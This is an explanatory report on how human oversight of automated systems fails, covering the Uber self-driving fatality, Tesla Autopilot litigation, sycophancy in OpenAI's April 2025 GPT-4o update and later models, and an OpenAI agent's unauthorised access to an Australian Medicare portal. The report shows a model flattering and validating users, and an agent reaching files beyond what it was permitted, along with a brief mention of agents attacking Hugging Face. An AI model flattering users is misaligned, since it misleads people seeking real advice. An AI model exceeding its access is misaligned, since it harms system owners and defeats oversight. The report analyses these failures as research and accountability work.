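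When it ended, the software calculated that the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed the system not to use maximum braking in that case, even to make the impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay would not by itself have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g, which in theory would have stopped it within 21 metres. But Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g and limited how quickly the force could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking within those limits would still have led to an impact at about 30 mph, so the software needed to recognise the danger sooner.

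The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

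### One operator and a camera

Uber told its operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat did the recording. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars, and argued that the tablet had made recording easier. The NTSB accepted that recording was easier, but pointed out that a second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention.

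A camera filmed the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so, like the police forces that did not audit their searches, it could not work out how often its human safeguard failed.

Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been disciplined, and had received an award for her performance. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. On the night of the crash her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one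 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a developer who improves a system can also make its supervisor less reliable. The system may still become safer overall, but the developer cannot assume the supervisor will catch as large a share of the remaining failures as before.

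Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators said they regularly met such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for them. Yet its software did not account for them. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department, and its head of operations served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

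### Who answered for the crash

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. No court therefore ruled on what Uber had done.

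Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The court could later reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour. Newsday (2023) reports that at the hearing the prosecutor argued that Vasquez had had one job, and her lawyer that such a crash had been only a matter of time.

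The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for what the defence was describing is a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a complex system fails, a human operator who had only limited control over what it did may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to deal with a situation they did not understand.

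The comparison with Vasquez is imperfect. She could have taken control at any time by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber had trained her and forbidden phones. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Streaming a television show at work is hard to describe as an involuntary lapse of attention. Someone who accepts a duty to protect strangers on the road and then ignores it deserves some blame, even if the job was badly designed.

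However, the same report lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address complacency as contributing causes. It also lists Herzberg's own crossing, which may have been affected by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Elish's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to blaming only Vasquez. Only her negligence led to a conviction, although the 18 phone violations suggest that another operator might well have been distracted too. A prosecutor has to decide whether one person broke the law, but a company that employs 254 operators in one city also has to estimate how many of them will be looking away at any given moment and plan for that number.

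### When a jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as a jury in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. This driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee had dropped his phone and was bending to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

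In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible. The law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla's share of the fault was 33%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026), which cites Electrek. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

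McGee's behaviour resembled Vasquez's, but McGee was a customer, whose attention Tesla could influence only through the car and what the company told buyers, while Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had selected, trained and filmed. That difference should have helped Tesla more than Uber. Uber nevertheless faced no jury, because it had settled and the prosecutor had cleared it. Electrek points out that jurors in the Tesla case saw internal company evidence and could consider how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

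The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not pay $200 million in punitive damages when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applying that limit to the $43 million would reduce Tesla's punitive damages to about $129 million.

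In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open then, so the division of fault may be overturned.

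### What a supervisor needs to know

Both companies relied on a driver to notice a failure without help. Nushi and colleagues claim that specifying human oversight requires knowing how a system fails. In practice, a workable specification covers which failures the supervisor should expect, how the system will signal them, how much time will remain, and what the supervisor may do.

| Part of the specification | What the operator had in Tempe |
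|---|---|
| Failures to expect | Training on the system's limits and on jaywalking pedestrians |
| Signal | None until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time remaining | 2 to 4 seconds for an operator already watching the road; about 1 second for Vasquez when she looked up |
| Permitted action | Full authority to brake or steer at any time |

Vasquez had full authority over the car, but without a timely alert she could use it effectively only if she was watching the road. An event earlier in the trip suggests that an alert could have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under full braking. An alert when the car first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact, would have left just enough time for her to react as quickly and make an emergency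 stop. However, this estimate relies on a single reaction to a different kind of alert, and she might have been slower to recognise a pedestrian.

Uber could not have sounded an alert for every object its sensors detected, because operators would soon have ignored the alerts. But the software kept changing its classification of this particular object, which was a sign that something was wrong. An alert after several changes could have warned the operator more than two seconds before the impact. To judge whether such a rule was practical, Uber would have had to count how often classifications changed in this way when there was no danger. Like the decision trees for captions, the rule would use the system's own data to predict a failure.

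After the crash, Uber corrected much of this. It returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even if braking can only soften an impact. Uber and Volvo also resolved the conflict between their systems so that Volvo's emergency braking stays on. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it limited its cars to 25 mph and a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

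### When to hand a case to a person

Computer scientists have studied the choice between a machine's decision and a person's under the name *learning to defer*. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a system should take account of the errors of the person who will receive the case, as well as its own. The basic rule is to hand over a case when the model's expected error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of asking. In symbols, for a case *x*, the system should defer if

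M(*x*) − H(*x*) > c

where M(*x*) is the model's expected error on that case, H(*x*) is the person's, and c is the cost of asking. All three must use the same unit. If some errors are worse than others, M and H should measure expected harm instead of the number of mistakes.

The imaginary diagnostic system from the beginning of this report makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, 40 of them among the 100 patients in one group. Suppose that a doctor would be wrong about 8% of the patients in either group, and that asking the doctor about 50 patients counts as much as one error, so c is 0.02.

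A hospital that knew only the overall error rates, 5% for the model and 8% for the doctor, would never ask the doctor. But for the small group, the model's error rate is 40%, 32 percentage points higher than the doctor's, which is far more than enough to justify asking. For everyone else, the model is wrong only about 1% of the time, and asking the doctor would lead to more errors.

| Policy | Errors | Cost of asking, in errors | Total |
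|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask the doctor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always ask the doctor | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ask only about the small group | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The hospital cannot find the best policy without separate failure rates for each kind of case. It needs these rates for the doctor too. If the small group's illnesses were also hard for people to recognise, and the doctor were wrong about 39% of these patients, asking the doctor would no longer be worthwhile.

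In a moving car, the operator's expected error also depends on the time left. An alert operator may handle a crossing pedestrian well with four seconds left, but even an alert operator can do little with 0.2 seconds. Uber's design left the hardest cases to operators when they were least likely to succeed. The harm from waiting also includes the loss of any braking the car could have done in the meantime.

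The calculation is harder still because H(*x*) varies with the person's attention. If a system improves and needs help less often, the person may become slower and less accurate when it does need help. A developer who measures operators for an hour in a simulator will probably underestimate the errors they will make after months of uneventful driving.

### What experiments show about human oversight

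People can supervise a system better if they can learn when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*. Participants repeatedly decided whether to accept recommendations from a simulated system whose errors the researchers controlled. They made better decisions when the errors consistently followed a simple rule than when the errors were complicated or partly random. One system can therefore be much harder to supervise than another with the same accuracy. The task was artificial and gave quick feedback, which makes learning easier than on a road, where a serious failure may occur once in thousands of trips.

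Knowledge of this kind can go out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make a system more accurate but the person and the system together less accurate. This happens when the new version makes mistakes on cases where the old one was reliable and users had learned to trust it. They propose measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They also describe a training method that penalises new errors, usually with some loss of accuracy. Developers therefore have to check an operator's training again after an update, even one that raises the test score.

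The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. The average loss relative to the better one was 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the system at the task, and to hurt when the system was better. Losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

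These results contradict the common assumption that adding a person to a good system will automatically make it better. They do not show that a human supervisor is useless. Most of the experiments let people use the system's advice on every case, whereas Vasquez was supposed to intervene in rare emergencies. An average over many tasks is also weak evidence of whether a person can prevent the few errors that would kill someone.

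*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found the same problem in a later medical trial, which gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers but often did not benefit from them. Researchers had prepared the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to examine a patient or decide which facts mattered.

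Long use of a system may also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will perform as well without the system as they did before it was introduced, should the system fail.

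Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues from similar evidence that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require of them. The policies can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame to the staff who use it. The objection applies beyond American agencies, because European law also requires human oversight of some AI systems. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to reject the plan.

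This proposal is difficult to apply because the best evidence about supervisors comes from real use, which the agency would not yet be allowed to begin. Simulators and closed tracks can provide some of that evidence, and a small, low-speed trial with two operators can provide more. Green's standard would at least have required Uber, before it removed the second operator, to measure how often its operators looked away. The cars already had the cameras to do this.

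Arizona did not require a company that tested cars with a person inside to apply for permission or describe how it would keep that person attentive. The state still had no application and review process twenty months after Herzberg's death, when the NTSB adopted its report. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review it before issuing a permit.

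## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests that passed and a release that was withdrawn

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars without measuring how often the remaining one looked away. OpenAI, by contrast, tested an update to its chatbot ChatGPT in several ways before releasing it in April 2025, and most of the results were good. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become far too flattering. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two explanations.

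The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model. Researchers call the update's fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval at the expense of better answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention that ChatGPT said a "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential" when a user mockingly asked whether it was a good business idea.

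That exchange was harmless, but OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People who ask a chatbot whether to quit a job often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and they have little reason to complain if it has just praised them.

### How the training changed

OpenAI's second and much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains an update. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large amount of data and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.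 Their relative weights determine how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

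An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. The candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering answer scores 5 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, and three changes each raise the weight of user ratings by ten percentage points.

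| Weight of user approval | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before the update | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 30%, with one change | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 40%, with two changes | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50%, with all three | 6.5 | 7.0 |

An engineer who tested each change alone, or any two together, would find that the candid answer still scored higher than the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher only when all the changes are combined, and training then favours flattery.

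OpenAI has not published its real weights or an experiment that isolates each change. Its diagnosis is plausible, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same thing, but outsiders can't check it.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI put the finished update through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Sycophancy, because no test in the release process measured it |
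| Expert testers | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | How common or serious a problem was |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Harm to an ordinary user from too much agreement |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |

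OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the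 problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. Readers of OpenAI's account can't tell whether that happened, because OpenAI chose what to publish.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return to the chatbot every day.

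OpenAI treated users' approval of the model as a reason to dismiss the testers' concern that it was too ingratiating, but users may have liked it partly because of that fault. There was still a reasonable case for the decision. The testers' objection was vague, and a company that cancelled a release whenever its staff felt uneasy would be putting their taste above its customers' preferences.

### Approval as both reward and test

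The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped train the update were also among the measures in the A/B test. If rewarding approval makes a model flatter people, and people approve of flattery, such a test will show an improvement. In the invented example, users give the flattering answer a 9 and the candid one a 5, so the worse model scores much higher. Testing it on a million people instead of a thousand would only measure their preference more precisely.

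The first sepsis alarm had a similar problem. It looked accurate when evaluators counted scores that already reflected the doctors' suspicions. In both cases the test was not independent of what had gone wrong. To find sycophancy, an evaluator needs a standard other than the user's approval. One test could present plans with known flaws and count how often the model's responses mention them. Another could describe a quarrel from each side and check whether both responses support the person describing it.

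The timing of user feedback made the problem worse. In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user can give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages a plan, then lose money on that plan six months later. The rating stays in the training data, but OpenAI will probably never hear about the loss.

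### What the rollback restored

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. The company's most vocal users complained immediately. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. British police, by comparison, were still using their face search algorithm two years after learning of its bias.

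But the rollback may not have removed all the sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored, an update from late March, may have had the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that the March update was one of those he meant. They write that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

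In March, the month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

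These cases cover a much longer period than the few days the withdrawn update was in use, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot. But they show why it matters how long such a fault lasts, and that removing its most obvious version after a weekend did not end the problem.

### The evaluation gap

A captioning system has one task, so its developer can test it by collecting photographs and asking people to judge the captions. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, and OpenAI's tests had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. The company said that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

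The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap" and attributes it to three limits.

- *Benchmarks often don't measure what they claim to.* A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If it uses multiple-choice questions, a model may find the right answers through shortcuts and get a score that overstates its ability.
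- *Scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use.* In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.
- *Nobody can anticipate every failure.* Researchers got around some models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

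The GPT-4o update is mainly an example of the second limit. The study of warm models is a very close parallel, because a change of personality made the answers worse and the damage didn't show up on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI can't really use the third limit as a defense, since it had already named this failure in its own rules.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for the same gap in 28 documented cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law. They found three recurring mistakes. Evaluators measure something easy instead of what matters, test performance at one moment and ignore lasting effects, and report averages that hide poor results on some subsets. Programs that write code, for example, scored well on tests of whether the code worked, but in one study nearly 40% of their solutions contained security weaknesses.

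Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring *utility*, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal. In a simplified form,

U = C(after) − C(before)

where C is a set of measurements of what the person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember later. By this standard, a chatbot that gives business advice succeeds if its users make better decisions, whether or not they enjoy the conversation. The measurement is expensive, because someone has to follow the users for weeks or months. It also needs a comparison group, since people's decisions may improve or deteriorate for other reasons.

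The 28 cases are better evidence that the gap exists than of how common it is. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected them from earlier publications to support an argument, and a set of failures can't show how often a good benchmark result turns out to be right. Some of the cases, including the first Epic sepsis model, don't involve generative AI.

### When users notice first

Anthropic had a different kind of failure a few months after OpenAI's. In early August 2025, users of its Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models, rather than to any change in the models.

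The first fault, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much worse, with 16% of the model's requests going to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard the most probable next word.

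Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not catch the problem in time, and neither did its usual practice of releasing changes to a small "canary" group first. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores hardly fell, and the scores were also noisy. If a model gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault in 0.8% of requests could lower the score by at most 0.8 points, so the test would probably miss it.

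The average also didn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user could get one bad answer after another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic started an investigation in late August and began to release a correction for the first fault on 4 September, a month after introducing the fault. On 12 September it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had found the causes. The correction did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September. Anthropic's privacy rules, which most users would want to keep, had slowed the search for the causes by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations.

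User feedback misled OpenAI but helped Anthropic, partly because the companies used different kinds of feedback. OpenAI relied on ratings and usage figures, which show that people liked an answer but not why. Anthropic's users described particular faults and sent examples, so engineers could look for the causes.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers used. Seven months later, in April 2026, it explained another decline in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again describes three separate changes. One reduced how long the model reasoned by default, another accidentally made it lose its earlier reasoning, and the third told it to keep its answers short. Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks without seeing any decline, but when it later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed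 a 3% drop. As before, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product had at first reproduced what users were reporting.

### The case for releasing and reversing

A developer could reply that these episodes show that the release process works. If no test can anticipate every failure, developers should release a change to a few people, watch what happens, extend it gradually and reverse it when something goes wrong. OpenAI made part of this argument when it wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find subtle problems.

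For many faults this is right. Thai characters in an English answer are annoying, easy to recognise and soon forgotten. Months of extra testing to prevent them would delay improvements that users want. A staged release also limits how many people a fault affects. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, a release to 1% of users would have reached about five million people instead of 500 million. Uber could not undo a collision, but software on a company's own servers is unusually easy to reverse.

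Still, a staged release protects people only if the developer is watching for the right problems. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first and decided to go ahead based on the result. A slower release judged by the same figures would probably have ended the same way.

This approach also leaves much of the detection to users, who caught the April update because its flattery was ridiculous. A slightly subtler version might have survived, as the March one did. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures look plausible enough for people to accept them as normal. Their paper offers no new data, but Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents and concluded that monitoring had missed 53% of them. This figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from one independent researcher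 and a small, unrepresentative sample. Automated use makes detection harder still, because a drop in quality that is obvious in conversation may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later, as a Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out.

Users also bear the harm until somebody notices it. Restoring the old model doesn't undo decisions people made on the new one's advice, such as quitting a job. An opt-in trial, which OpenAI has since proposed for some updates, would at least let people choose whether to take that risk.

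People can't report a change properly if they don't know it happened. Altman announced the April update on social media as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had included too little detail in its release notes. Anthropic's users had the same complaint in 2026, and one asked the company to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed".

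### What OpenAI changed, and whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including problems of personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and an A/B test looked good. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

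In Bovens's terms, however, OpenAI explained itself without a forum that could question its answers or check whether it kept its promises. It also still had strong reasons to please its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company was under its greatest competitive pressure ever. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

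By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to push back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says its safeguards in long conversations have improved. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon let customers choose a friendlier personality.

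*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models from several years by release date and finds that sycophancy has not fallen since 2024. If anything, it has risen slightly, though this could be chance. Every model gave users more reasons for their position than against it. However, chatbots that the researchers had made even more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices.

Results for individual developers are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the third generation only reversed the second's small deterioration. Anthropic reports some progress. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), its automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 and Opus 5 a score of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic ran about 4,000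 trials per model, but it published the averages without margins of error and was evaluating its own product.

The answer also depends on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored at or near 0% on older tests of sycophancy, such as those that check whether a model accepts a false premise. The researchers took this to mean that the tests had become too easy. They still found sycophancy with a newer test, which looks for excessive efforts to protect the user's self-image. Their samples were very small, but a developer who ran only the older tests could truthfully report finding no problem.

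Researchers often test models through an API, a connection for programmers, while most people use an app or a website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts through both routes. Other people had already judged the writer of each account to be at fault, so the researchers could check whether a model took the writer's side anyway. The results differed between the routes, so a model's score through the API may not describe the chatbot that most people use.

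## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal: who was told, and when

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal without authorisation. Nobody in Australia noticed, and the government learned of it only from an email OpenAI sent almost twelve weeks later. By contrast, users noticed the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 almost immediately.

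The portal gives researchers statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal holds no individual medical or financial data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government was angrier about how long OpenAI had waited to disclose the incident and whom it had told.

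### Ninety-seven days

Services Australia runs the portal. On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, arranges them by date in Australian time. The agent reached the files on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

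| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous event | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the files | | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 29 | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 1 | Government |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 4 | Government |
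| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 4 | Government |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 5 | Government |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the government for 14. OpenAI may not have known about the incident during the first 54 days. It found the incident in a review of past tests, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, and 29 is a minimum because the security team may have recorded the incident before 12 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September and did not raise the incident, according to Guardian Australia's reporting, as relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about it yet.

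The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, in an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff found it 35 and a half hours later during what the agency calls a daily sweep, so they probably missed it on Thursday. They began to check the report on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday.

Dividing the days by who held the information is a little unfair to the government, since OpenAI's choice of inbox probably caused part of the government's delay. It also slightly understates the government's responsibility, because the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion for 83 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine that failure too.

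The published timeline is much more detailed for the government than for OpenAI. It gives the minute Services Australia opened the email, but doesn't cover what OpenAI did between 12 August and 10 September. Parliament could make a minister hand over her officials' messages, but nobody had published OpenAI's messages.

### A report about somebody else's flaw

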